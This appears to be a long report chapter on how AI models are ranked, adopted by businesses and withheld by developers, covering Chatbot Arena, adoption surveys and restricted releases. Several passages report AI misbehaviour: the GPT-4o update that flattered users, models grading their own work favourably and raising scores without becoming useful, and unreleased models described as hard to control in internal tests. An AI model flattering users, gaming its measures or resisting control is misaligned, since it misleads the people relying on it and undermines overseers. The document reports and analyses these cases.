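Chatbot Arena is a website where people type a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method scores each model by how often it wins and how strong its opponents are. The questions are new each time, so firms can't simply train their models to memorise the answers. The site became one of the industry's most watched rankings.

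*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined two million of these contests, involving 243 models. It found that the site let a few large developers test many versions in private and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions in a single month before it released Llama 4. Developers could also list a version on the public leaderboard that customers couldn't use.

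Testing many versions and publishing only the highest score raises the published score even if all the versions are equally good. Suppose random error moves each score up or down by a typical 10 points (one standard deviation). The highest of 27 scores will then be about 20 points too high on average. A firm that tests one version and publishes the result gets no such increase.

Large developers also received far more data from the site. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights shared less than a third. To measure the data's effect, the researchers trained a model on different mixtures. When the share of Arena data rose from zero to 70%, the model's win rate on a test built from similar questions rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Part of that gain may be real, since a model trained on what people ask should answer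 such questions better, but it doesn't measure how well the model does tasks such as a company's accounts.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the site. Their complaint about private testing is still serious because it concerns how the scores are produced. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) objects more broadly that such votes reward answers that persuade a typical user with a typical question. A voter who reads two answers for a minute cannot reward a model for staying accurate through a week's work.

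### A model that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. The new version praised users and agreed with them so readily that many complained, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In a review published on 2 May, the company said that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this, together with other changes, had weakened the signal that limited flattery.

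OpenAI's usual tests of the update looked good, and people who tried it in a small trial seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but the company trusted the test and trial results and released the update.

This is a worse problem for the market argument than a rigged leaderboard, because the ratings came from real customers and measured something they wanted at that moment. Someone who asks about a bad business plan may enjoy hearing that it is brilliant, give the answer a thumbs-up, and lose money on the plan a year later. By then the rating is already part of the training data, and nobody will connect it with the loss.

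OpenAI reacted quickly because the flattery was extreme and easy to show to others. A slightly flattering model might have raised satisfaction and kept subscribers for months without public complaint. Advertising would make flattery more tempting, since a firm that sells ads earns more the longer people stay.

### Why training favors work a computer can check

Reinforcement learning requires scoring a very large number of attempts. Suppose a training run uses a million attempts. If a computer can check each one for a tenth of a cent, the checking costs $1,000. If an expert paid $100 an hour needs 15 minutes for each, it costs $25 million and takes 250,000 hours. Firms therefore get much more training for their money in programming and mathematics than in work that only people can judge.

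Human verdicts are also less consistent. The maintainers in METR's study rejected almost a third of the human-written changes that their own projects had accepted, and a model trained on such verdicts would learn partly from noise. Firms can cheaply have another model grade the work, but Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. A model trained to satisfy such a grader could keep scoring higher without becoming more useful. Even an automatic test rewards only what it checks, so training on a test that ignores untidy code does not teach the model to write tidy code.

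Firms have to build many of these training exercises by hand. Mechanize, which makes such exercises for AI models, describes one engineer spending a week on an exercise that fixes a single observed failure. Many such fixes would add up to the small, regular improvement expected under the market argument, but only in areas where firms build exercises. The same bias toward those areas may be why progress on WeirdML never sped up.

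### Skills that have to be learned on the job

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that for most work this limit is more basic than cost. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Reed starts from the premise that AI models become good at what they practise, and that developers lack the material for models to practise most jobs.

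Programming is the exception because the text programmers leave behind is the work itself. For most other jobs, the internet has descriptions and advice but no step-by-step record of anyone doing the work. Many people have written about how to raise money from investors, but no public collection has thousands of complete negotiations with their results. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary about chess instead of games. Because the examples don't exist, learning more from each one wouldn't help.

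Reed concludes that models will learn many skills only when customers across the economy use them and agree to share what happened. Simulating the missing practice isn't enough, in Reed's view, for two reasons. First, a laboratory that doesn't know what success looks like in a job can't tell whether its simulation is accurate, so it may only be improving a model's score in an artificial world. Second, some of the information doesn't exist until a product is on sale. Nobody knows whether customers will want a new service at a certain price until they have had the chance to buy it, and even a perfect simulator can't include choices that people haven't made yet.

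If that is right, selling AI both pays for research and provides practice. A firm with customers in hospitals or factories can then improve its models in ways that a better-funded rival without such customers can't. Progress in each field would depend on when firms entered it and how quickly they got useful feedback.

Reed calls part of the argument a guess, and the strong version of it looks wrong. Models met 65% of Epoch AI's requirements without ever having worked there, so a good deal of skill carries over from other training. Reed also uses board games to illustrate the difference between talking about a task and doing it, and says Claude isn't great at one called Dominion. Models have since done better at other games. Mantell and Stewart report that within six months the best models went from struggling to beat the computer card game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at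 its basic difficulty. Models have less knowledge of the sequel, which came out in 2026, but GPT-6 Astra still won 35% of games at its hardest setting. The best human players win about 95%, so models still have a lot to learn, but they can clearly pick up some of a new game without years of records to study.

However, players find out who won a game, while negotiators may never learn whether a better deal was possible. Reed's argument is strongest for work like negotiation, where practice alone wouldn't be enough because nobody knows the right answer even afterwards.

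### How customers punish a model that only looks good

Defenders of the market argument can reply that customers use AI repeatedly and will drop a model that tops a leaderboard but fails at their own work. Programming customers on OpenRouter abandon old models within weeks, so a firm that spent a year raising its leaderboard scores would have little time to profit from them.

Customers can also test models on work that the developers have never seen. Specific Labs' *Introducing Real-SWE* (2026) uses ten tasks, such as billing and tax calculations, from private code licensed from companies. The best system, Claude Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, completed 38.8% of its attempts. Ten tasks are too few to rank systems reliably, but developers could not have found the solutions on the public internet and trained on them.

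A larger private test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 14 specialist suppliers and covers fields from chip design to law. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) report in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% when the test launched in November 2026. Later that month, about a week after Google released Gemini 4 Neon, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, called Neon an impressive improvement but still overrated. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI had put Astra well behind Fable 5.2 on the work of Epoch's own staff. Both tests could be right, because a model can be the most useful one for some customers and a poor choice for others. To find out, a buyer has to try the model on the work in question.

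If one model completes 60% of a customer's tasks and another completes 70%, the customer needs to test each model on about 360 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A company that runs coding agents all day can collect those results in hours, but a law firm that drafts ten large contracts a month would need three years for each model, and by then both models would be out of date.

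The customer also has to know which tasks succeeded. METR's first trial is a problem for the defenders' argument, because its developers used AI repeatedly on their own code and still wrongly thought it was saving them time. Repeated use corrects a false impression only if somebody compares results with and without the tool, or if failures are obvious, as when a program crashes. Twenty extra minutes spent checking a suggestion are easy to miss.

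The correction is therefore fastest where customers do a lot of similar work and can soon tell whether each result is right. Writing code that must run is one example, and sorting large numbers of documents is another if staff check a sample. Correction is slower when a result takes months to become clear, as with a business strategy, or when the user lacks the knowledge to judge it, as with much medical advice. It may hardly happen at all when people enjoy the fault, so mild flattery could survive much longer than extreme flattery.

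Even in programming, some problems take time to appear. Badly organised code can run perfectly when a company accepts it but make every later change more expensive. The manager who bought the tool sees work finished sooner, and a maintainer has to fix the code the following year. METR's maintainers noticed such problems because reading code carefully is their job. A firm that skips this review to save money will get no warning until it has to pay for the later changes.

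In fields where errors are corrected slowly, published scores can rise for years while usefulness barely improves. That can change quickly if somebody finds an easy way to check the work. Developers could then use the check in training as well as testing, and a skill they had neglected might improve within a few releases. Customers in that field would see a sudden improvement, even if the general index stayed on its existing trend.

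## How quickly do businesses and workers adopt better AI, and why not faster?

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, and about one in six US employees uses it every day. Both shares are growing, but far more slowly than the capability of the models on sale. Part of the delay comes from costs and risks that buyers are right to consider. Much of the rest is because the people who would have to do the work of adoption would not receive the gains.

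### From first use to redesigned work

A business can try AI, start using it regularly, move to the newest models and tools, and finally reorganise its work around them. Far fewer businesses have reached the last stage than the first.

The best source on first use is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which asks some 200,000 US businesses every two weeks whether they used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) put the share using AI at 19.8% in early May. Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that it had reached 25.0% by December, and that 28.2% of businesses expected to be using AI within six months. The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms.

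Businesses used to overestimate how quickly they would adopt AI. In 2023 they expected the share using it to grow by more than a quarter in six months, but it grew by 14%, according to TechInformed. The latest share, however, is 2.3 percentage points higher than they predicted six months earlier.

The polling company Gallup measures regular AI use by surveying a random sample of US employees. Its latest results are in Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, and its 2025 results are in Kemp's *AI Use at Work Rises*.

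| Employees who use AI at work | August 2025 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A few times a year or more | 45% | 53% |
| A few times a week or more | 23% | 32% |
| Daily | 10% | 16% |

Daily users grew from 22% to 30% of all users, so people who already used AI were also using it more often. Most use is still light. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries and found that they used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week.

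The speed at which customers move to better models is harder to measure, because the Census question doesn't distinguish a business using an old free chatbot from one running the newest agents. Sellers' data suggest that this speed varies widely. Software developers on OpenRouter switch within weeks, while some of OpenAI's business users have never tried its reasoning features.

Agents are also spreading more slowly than chatbots. *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey by the consulting firm McKinsey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), found that 47% of respondents worked for organisations that were scaling up chatbots beyond the pilot stage. About 20% said the same of coding agents. Among organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue, the share scaling agents in at least one business function rose from 27% to 40% in a year, while it stayed at 22% among smaller ones.

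Few organisations have redesigned their work around AI. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) analysed businesses' answers to extra questions that the Census Bureau asked between November 2025 and February 2026. Of the businesses that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and 66% used it only to help people with existing tasks. In Gallup's May 2026 survey, 14% of employees at organisations with AI strongly agreed that it had transformed how work gets done.

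Tinkoff and colleagues looked separately at 92 "high performers", respondents who credited AI with at least 5% of their organisation's profit and called its value significant. Nearly three quarters of them had fundamentally redesigned workflows because of AI, compared with a quarter of other respondents. Redesign may have produced those profits, but companies that already profit from AI also have more reason to redesign.

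### Why the surveys disagree

Estimates of AI use range from 25% to nearly 90%. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares the Census survey with the Real-Time Population Survey, which covers individuals, and the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's Survey of Business Uncertainty, which covers executives. *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (FRED Blog, 2026) describes an index from the payments company Ramp that counts businesses that paid an AI company in a given month. *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) gives the index's latest value, and *THE DAILY SCRAPE* (Orrell, 2026) relays a World Bank figure for US firms.

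| Survey or index | What it counts | Date | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau | Businesses, each counted once | December 2026 | 25% |
| Real-Time Population Survey | Workers who use generative AI in their jobs | November 2025 | 41% |
| World Bank | Formal firms | 2025–26 | 43% |
| Gallup | Employees who use AI at least a few times a year | August 2026 | 53% |
| Ramp | Businesses in its sample that pay for AI | September 2026 | 56% |
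| Survey of Business Uncertainty | Firms, weighted by number of employees | November 2025 | 78% |
| McKinsey | Respondents whose organisation regularly uses AI | May to June 2026 | Nearly 90% |

Larger firms are more likely to use AI, so the adoption rate is higher when firms are weighted by number of employees. Census results charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) show that about 41% of the largest firms used AI in October 2026, against 21% to 24% of those with fewer than 50 employees. By Allen's figures, 95% of US firms have fewer than 50 employees and together employ 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employ 56%. Combining these figures gives an adoption rate of about 23% if each firm counts equally and about 34% if firms are weighted by employees. Bonney and colleagues found a similar difference a year earlier, with 18% unweighted and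 32% weighted.

Allen thinks the surveys disagree mainly because they differ in their samples and in the unit counted. Those differences can't be the whole explanation, since adoption among even the largest firms in the Census survey is far below the 78% in the executive survey. The definition of AI also matters, because the executive survey covers seven kinds of technology, including robotics and data processing with machine learning. Counting only large language models lowers its figure to 54%.

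Question wording has a large effect even within one survey. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used "in producing goods or services". According to EIG, the share of businesses reporting AI use was 10% that September and 17.3% two months later, when the question was broader. Allen found that reported use rose by 47% in professional services but by 159% in manufacturing, presumably because many manufacturers used AI in the office rather than on the production line. Willison notes that on 19 October 2026 the Bureau began asking about "Super Intelligence or SI" to comply with an executive order. The December figure therefore probably comes from a question about a term few businesses use, although the form explains the term.

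The sources also differ in who provides the data. About a tenth of Census respondents say they don't know whether their business uses AI. Executives know more but may feel pressure to report that they are keeping up. Ramp records actual payments, so businesses can't exaggerate their spending, but its customers are not a random sample of businesses, and its data miss free tools and AI features inside other software. McKinsey's 1,719 respondents come from 97 countries, and 36% work for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census survey is the best guide to the share of US businesses that use AI, although only about 10% of the businesses approached for the extra AI questions replied.

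### Hours saved and company results

Workers who use AI report modest time savings. In the November 2024 round of the Real-Time Population Survey, users of generative AI said it saved them 5.4% of their working hours, or about two hours in a 40-hour week. Averaged over users and non-users, the saving was 1.4%. In Denmark, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records. They reported in 2025 that users saved about 3% of their time and that AI had no sizeable effect on pay or recorded hours. The time savings in both studies are workers' own estimates, which may be wrong. Programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down.

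Company-wide gains have been smaller still. Yotzov and colleagues found that 89% of executives saw no effect from AI on their own firm's productivity over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three. A revised version of the study, which Orrell summarises, estimates that AI has added 0.2 percentage points a year to productivity growth so far and will add 0.6 points a year over the next three years.

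McKinsey's respondents are more positive, but they too report gains for themselves more often than for their companies. Eighty percent said AI had improved their own productivity, while 37% said it had contributed anything to their organisation's profit before interest and tax. That share has not changed since 2025, although more organisations now use AI widely.

Both can be true if the work that AI speeds up was not what held the company back. Suppose a software project takes ten weeks, three for writing code and seven for deciding what to build, reviewing the work and getting approval. If AI halves the time for writing code, the project still takes eight and a half weeks. A consultant quoted in *AI's anti-change agents* (Peck, 2026) describes many companies where programmers write code faster but nobody decides any faster what to do with it.

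National statistics show little effect from AI so far. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) found that AI's contribution to US productivity growth appeared small and that the recent improvement in productivity probably had older causes. Most of the analysis dates from June 2026.

### Hybrid corn, electric motors and the J-curve

Economists have long studied why useful technologies spread slowly. In 1957 Zvi Griliches published a study of hybrid corn, which gave American farmers higher yields. He described its spread in each area with an S-shaped curve:

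share of land = *K* / (1 + e^−(*a* + *bt*))

*K* is the share at which adoption levels off, *a* sets the starting date, *t* is time in years and *b* is the speed of adoption. Adoption takes about 4.4/*b* years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level. In Iowa, *b* was close to 1, so this took a little over four years.

Southern farmers adopted hybrid corn later and more slowly. Seed that suited Iowa did not suit Alabama, so breeders had to develop hybrids for each region, and they began where they could sell the most seed. Once suitable seed was available, farmers adopted it faster where it raised their profits more. Griliches therefore explained much of the delay by ordinary business decisions, without assuming that some farmers were backward. AI developers have similarly built tools first for programming, where customers pay most.

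The same formula gives a rough estimate of how fast businesses are adopting AI. Under the broader Census question, use rose from 17.3% to 25.0% in about a year. If every business eventually adopts AI, this implies a *b* of about 0.47, and going from 10% to 90% would take around nine years. The series is too short to support a forecast, and it shows only whether businesses use AI, not how much. Corn was also easier to try than AI. A farmer could plant a few acres and compare the harvests that autumn, while a company that wants the full benefit of AI may have to change how several departments work.

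Electric motors are a better comparison for that kind of change. In 1990, the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted them. Companies opened the first central power stations in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors supplied less than 5% of the factories' mechanical power. They reached about half only around 1920.

Factories had been built around one large steam engine that turned long overhead shafts, with belts carrying power from the shafts to the machines. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts, which saved some fuel but didn't change how the work was done. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Builders could then put up lighter, single-storey factories, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work, and one breakdown no longer stopped the whole factory. Owners of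 sound old buildings had little reason to scrap them early, so many waited. Factory productivity accelerated in the 1920s, and David linked about half of the acceleration to electric motors.

The productivity J-curve, a theory by the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson, explains why output can look worse before it looks better. Suppose a company's 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. The company moves five of them to redesigning its work around AI, and output falls to $9.5 million a year for two years. In the third year the five return to their old jobs, and the new way of working raises output to $11 million, 10% above its original level.

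| Year | People producing goods | Output | Measured output per employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | $10.0 million | $100,000 |
| 1 | 95 | $9.5 million | $95,000 |
| 2 | 95 | $9.5 million | $95,000 |
| 3 | 100 | $11.0 million | $110,000 |

The statistics count the five workers' salaries in the first two years but not the valuable new process they were building. Productivity therefore seems to fall and then jump, although the real improvement was more gradual. When the three economists corrected US figures for similar investments linked to computers and software, productivity at the end of 2017 was about 16% higher than in the official figures.

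The J-curve can't establish that large gains will follow today's flat results, because a useless technology would produce flat results too. Under the J-curve, only companies that make the investment see gains, and most of McKinsey's respondents had not redesigned their work. Many companies may therefore be like the factory owner who replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts.

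### What holds a business back today

Redesigning workflows takes time from people who already have jobs to do. A company has to work out which steps to drop, who makes which decisions, and how to use the staff time saved. Executives at a private dinner that Peck attended thought entire workflows might need redesigning, and one had inherited a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought.

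Checking AI's work also takes time. Suppose a person needs *T* minutes to do a task and *c* minutes to check the AI's attempt, and the AI succeeds with probability *p*. If the person redoes every failure from the start, the average time with AI is

*c* + (1 − *p*)*T*

AI saves time only if its success rate is higher than the time needed to check its work divided by the time the task takes without AI. If an hour's task takes 20 minutes to check, AI has to succeed more than a third of the time. If a contract takes a lawyer an hour to write and 45 minutes to check, AI has to succeed more than three quarters of the time, so a model that improves from 60% to 70% would still not save the lawyer time.

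Some mistakes are too expensive to risk even when rare. If an agent saves a bank $2 on each transaction but makes a $3,000 mistake once in every thousand, the bank loses an average of $1 per transaction. A consulting executive told Peck that companies that think they might be liable are stopping the activity. Banks worry, for example, about who pays when an agent buys something the customer didn't want.

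Employees may have good reasons not to share what AI can do for them. If someone learns to finish a day's work by lunchtime, they may get more work, or a colleague may lose their job. In McKinsey's survey, 39% of respondents expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the next year. If employees keep quiet, they get a shorter day, but the company doesn't learn anything it could use to reorganise. Allen cites early surveys in which many employees used AI without their managers' knowledge or approval, although he doubts that hidden use still explains much of the difference between surveys.

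Skills vary even among people in the same job. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) found that generative AI is used across many occupations and tasks, but that in most of them fewer than half of workers use it. If adoption depended only on what the models can do, people with very similar tasks would make more similar choices. Training and encouragement probably explain part of the difference. Gallup found that employees who strongly agreed that their manager supported AI were 1.7 times as likely to use it frequently, though managers may be more supportive of AI in teams where it already works well.

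Integration means connecting a model to a company's records and software while controlling what it can see and change. Much of the cost of integration is the same however many people use the result, which helps explain why large companies are ahead. If a connection costs $200,000 and saves each employee $500 a year, a company with 1,000 employees recovers the cost in under five months, while one with 20 employees needs 20 years. Coding agents may lower this cost. Almost a third of McKinsey's respondents said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with such agents. One in five said their organisation had restricted its use of AI because of running costs.

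A company may also wait because it expects a better model. Suppose connecting today's model costs $100,000 and brings in $60,000 a year. Next year's model will cost $60,000 to connect and bring in $90,000 a year. Over three years, the company makes $80,000 if it buys now and keeps the old model, or $120,000 if it waits a year. But if it can put the new model into the system it built for the old one, it makes $140,000 by starting now. Rapid improvement is therefore a reason to wait only when a company would have to throw away its earlier work, so systems that make it easy to change models encourage companies to start early.

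### Sensible caution or market failure?

A delay in adopting AI is sensible if the total cost of adopting now, counting everyone affected, is greater than the total benefit. The delay is a market failure if adopting now would be worthwhile overall but the people who decide wouldn't receive enough of the gain to do it.

| Cause of delay | Mostly sensible or a failure? |
|---|---|
| Redesign of work | Sensible for each company, but a failure where others can copy its lessons for free |
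| Checking | Sensible |
| Liability | Sensible where one company gets both the gain and the loss, otherwise often a failure |
| Staff incentives | A failure inside the company |
| Skills | Partly a failure, since trained employees can leave |
| Integration | Sensible, particularly for small companies |
| Waiting for a better model | Sensible, unless companies are waiting for one another's lessons |

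Liability can block uses of AI that are worthwhile overall, as well as uses that aren't. Suppose an AI shopping agent saves a customer and a shop a combined $5 per purchase, but its mistakes cost the customer's bank an average of $3. The savings exceed the losses, but the bank bears the losses and gains nothing, so it blocks the purchases. If the shop paid the bank $4 per purchase, all three could benefit, provided the customer and shop agreed on how to split the remaining $1. A clear rule on who pays for mistakes would make such deals easier. If the agent saved only $2 per purchase and its mistakes still cost $3, no such rule would make it worth using.

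The strongest case of market failure is in finding out how to use AI well, because other businesses can copy what one learns without paying for the work. A hospital might spend $2 million working out how to reorganise its billing and save $1.5 million. If 20 other hospitals could then copy the method and save $1 million each, the experiment would be worth far more than it cost, but no hospital would want to go first. Consulting firms solve part of this problem by charging many clients for the same lessons. AlixPartners, a consulting firm, told Peck that its business was increasing as companies tried to work out what to do with AI.

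Companies can fix bad staff incentives themselves, for example by promising that nobody will lose their job for revealing a faster method. Subsidising every AI purchase would be a poor remedy for any of these failures. It would also pay companies to skip sensible checks and reward a company that buys licences as much as one that works out a new method.

### Does deployment put a speed limit on AI?

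Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Narayanan made two separate claims in *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, his April 2025 discussion with Ajeya Cotra. He said that society will adopt AI slowly, however capable it becomes, and that slow adoption will also hold back capability, because AI has to learn many tasks inside real organisations.

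The second claim matters more for the pace of improvement, and it resembles Reed's argument that models must learn many skills on the job. Developers of a travel-booking agent, for example, have to wait for unusual cases to occur, and customers may refuse to use the agent while it still makes mistakes. Narayanan emphasized the consequences of errors. A research report written by an AI tool can be useful despite a few mistakes, because a person will read it, but a shopping agent can spend someone's money by mistake. He also distinguished capability from reliability, since a model that can do a task once may not do it dependably enough to be sold.

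Cotra replied that skill might carry over from areas where models can easily practice. She suggested that ten million attempts at video games might reduce the real examples a model needs to become a lawyer from ten million to ten thousand. Models might also be unreliable because they lack one or two abilities, such as noticing their own mistakes. If developers supplied those abilities, they would not have to make each product reliable separately.

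Cotra also replied that replacing every job would take a long time because the most cautious professions would hold out, but a dangerous or transformative use needs only one willing user, and criminals would adopt AI without waiting for regulators. She was most worried that AI companies would use their models mainly for their own research and put little effort into products. Outsiders would then see little change until very capable systems arrived all at once. Narayanan thought this unlikely because he expected much of the learning to happen through deployment, but he agreed that more openness about companies' internal use would help settle the question.

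They also agreed on some tests. Narayanan said he would change his mind considerably if developers trained a real-world skill mostly in a laboratory, or if a general assistant that could send emails and book flights worked well enough within a year or two for him to want to use it. He said he would also find a weaker test suggested by Cotra very convincing, an agent that was reliable but too slow and expensive to sell.

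Evidence since then supports each of them on a different claim. Models' programming skill has improved very fast through training on tasks that a computer can check, so slow adoption in the wider economy did not limit it. In Epoch AI's tests of ordinary office work, models met many individual requirements but still did not meet any standard in full, which fits Narayanan's point about reliability. His claim about slow adoption has held up best. Twenty months after the discussion, three quarters of US businesses told the Census Bureau that they had not used AI in the previous two weeks or did not know whether they had.

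### Steady capability, uneven usage

Usage can rise in bursts even when capability improves by the same amount every year. Imagine 1,000 businesses that each have one task for AI, and a model whose success rate rises by ten percentage points a year. The businesses need different success rates before AI saves them time, because some can check its work more easily than others.

| Year | Model's success rate | Businesses using AI | New users that year |
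|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0 | – |
| 1 | 40% | 50 | 50 |
| 2 | 50% | 150 | 100 |
| 3 | 60% | 600 | 450 |
| 4 | 70% | 900 | 300 |
| 5 | 80% | 1,000 | 100 |

Sales jumped in the third year because many businesses needed a success rate between 50% and 60%, not because the model improved unusually fast. Someone who judged AI by its sales would think there had been a breakthrough that year and a slowdown soon after. If every business also needed two years to connect the model and redesign its work, the jump would come in the fifth year, two years after the improvement that caused it.

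Uneven growth in usage can then make capability improve unevenly. Suppose each business pays the same amount for AI, and developers fund research only from a fixed share of their revenue. Research spending triples in the second year, quadruples in the third, and grows by 50% in the fourth and 11% in the fifth. If each tenfold increase in spending adds ten points of capability, the yearly gains are 4.8, 6.0, 1.8 and 0.5 points. Developers could not sustain the steady improvement that the table assumed.

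Real developers have two protections against this. Existing customers can buy more, so revenue depends on how much people use AI as well as how many use it. Anthropic's revenue has grown very quickly even though most businesses still don't use AI. Allen notes that heavy use in a few fields, such as software engineering, might be enough to justify the industry's investment. Investors can also pay for research before customers do. Lichtenberg reports that companies worldwide will spend more than $1 trillion on AI-related capital in 2026.

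Investors will continue only if they expect buyers to catch up, and the signs are mixed. Sixty percent of McKinsey's respondents expected their organisations to spend more on AI over the next year. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote that companies outside the technology sector were pulling back because they had seen no financial return. His data show flat revenue per worker and profit margins at large American companies other than the seven biggest technology firms. A company with flat margins can still be spending more on AI, so these figures are better evidence of disappointing returns than of falling demand. If returns remain disappointing, developers will have to bring their research spending closer to what customers pay, and the models will improve more slowly even if researchers have plenty of ideas.

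## What happens when firms keep their best models to themselves?

If a firm withholds its best model, customers have to wait until the firm releases it or a rival sells one that is just as good. The leading American developers are usually within a few months of one another in capability, so the wait is short when only one of them holds back. It could be much longer if they all hold back for the same reason. By late 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both had models that many of their employees thought too dangerous to release.

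### Reasons to sell and reasons to wait

A firm that sells its best model immediately earns money while the model is still better than the alternatives, and learns from customers, who try things that its own testers didn't think of. Delay can be expensive. Under Zhang and colleagues' formula for OpenRouter, a developer's market share would fall from 27% to about 21% if it released its next model six weeks late while everyone else kept improving.

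Other considerations may outweigh these losses. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025, about AI that automates AI research. The interviewers asked whether companies would release models that could meaningfully speed up that research. Twelve researchers said that selling such a model would help competitors catch up. Ten mentioned scarce computing power, because chips being used to serve customers can't run experiments. Six mentioned copying, including distillation. But ten thought that companies would have to release their models to satisfy investors and bring in revenue.

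Of the 20 researchers who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep these models internal, four expected companies to sell them, and six thought it would depend on factors such as company culture and government action. Only 25 of the 182 people invited took part, so their answers are more useful for understanding the arguments than for estimating how common each view is in the field.

Governments can also decide who gets a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department cited unspecified national security concerns and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest frontier models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. But some of the researchers thought a government might step in to stop a company from keeping to itself a model that can do AI research.

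### Would one of several rivals always sell?

Suppose five firms have equally good models and none is on sale. Any one firm could start selling and take all the revenue, so this situation should soon end. On this argument, a firm can keep its best model off the market for long only if no rival has anything close to it.

The cost of starting to sell could change this. Suppose customer support, monitoring for misuse and other preparations cost $10 million. A sole seller earns $100 million, but if several firms sell identical models, they cut prices until revenue only covers their running costs, and each loses its $10 million. If every firm expects its rivals to follow, perhaps none will start selling. This is possible but unlikely in AI, because the models are not identical and competition has not pushed prices down that far. Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was about twice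 what it spent on computing.

A firm can sell a weaker model and keep its best one to itself. One researcher in Field and colleagues' study expected companies to train a large model, never release it, and use it to train cheaper models for customers. Another estimated that $100,000 of computing might do research worth $1 million in salaries. If customers would pay $200,000 for what the same chips could produce, the company would get five times as much value by using them for research.

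That ratio can't hold for every chip. A company would give the model its most valuable research jobs first, so each further job would be worth less. It would therefore move chips to research only until the next chip would be worth as much serving customers, and would normally use some chips for each. Rivals also limit how weak the company's product can be. If they are three months behind and sell their best models, the company can hold back about three months of progress and still match them.

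A withheld model can still benefit customers later. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that companies' use of their best systems in research affects which products appear and when.

### Restricted releases in 2026

Anthropic let some organisations use Claude Mythos Preview before the general public. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that one of them, Mozilla, used it to find and fix 271 security flaws in Firefox. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, it was the first model to complete every step of a simulated break-in to a computer network. Google also offered Gemini 4 Carbon to selected users first.

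Landolt and colleagues modelled why a firm might release a model in stages. An attacker has to find a software flaw and write code that exploits it, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it. If both sides get a better model on the same day, both speed up, but the defender still has more steps to finish. If defenders get the model first, they can fix many flaws while attackers are still using the previous generation. In the simulations, giving defenders early access was better for both them and the firm than immediate release or complete secrecy.

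The firm's payoff in this model includes the defenders' welfare, so the result applies to a firm that already cares about them or has another reason to act as if it does. The estimates of what attackers and defenders could do came from a panel of language models. These estimates support giving defenders access first more than they support any particular number of weeks of early access.

In November 2026, Mills described models that had not been released even to selected customers. Recent advances had shocked researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI, and the models had been difficult or impossible to control in some internal tests. Employees were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and whether to train new ones at all. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said keeping a model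 internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

Public results support the claim that these models are unusually strong, at least in mathematics. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. An unreleased OpenAI model helped prove hundreds of other results. These proofs don't show how much better the models would be at doing a customer's accounts.

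Some people see a compromise in which companies keep their strongest models internal and give outsiders access only through particular products for business, science or mathematics. Deployed capability would then rise in the fields those products covered but might not improve elsewhere.

### How far ahead are internal models?

A firm may use the same model internally that it sells, so internal use alone doesn't prove that customers have a weaker one. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) therefore separates internally deployed models, which do privileged work such as AI research inside a company, from unreleased models, which few or no outsiders can use. Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 all seem to have been used internally before their release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025), but that doesn't establish for how long.

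A few cases allow rough estimates of the lag between a capable internal model and a public one.

| Evidence | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|
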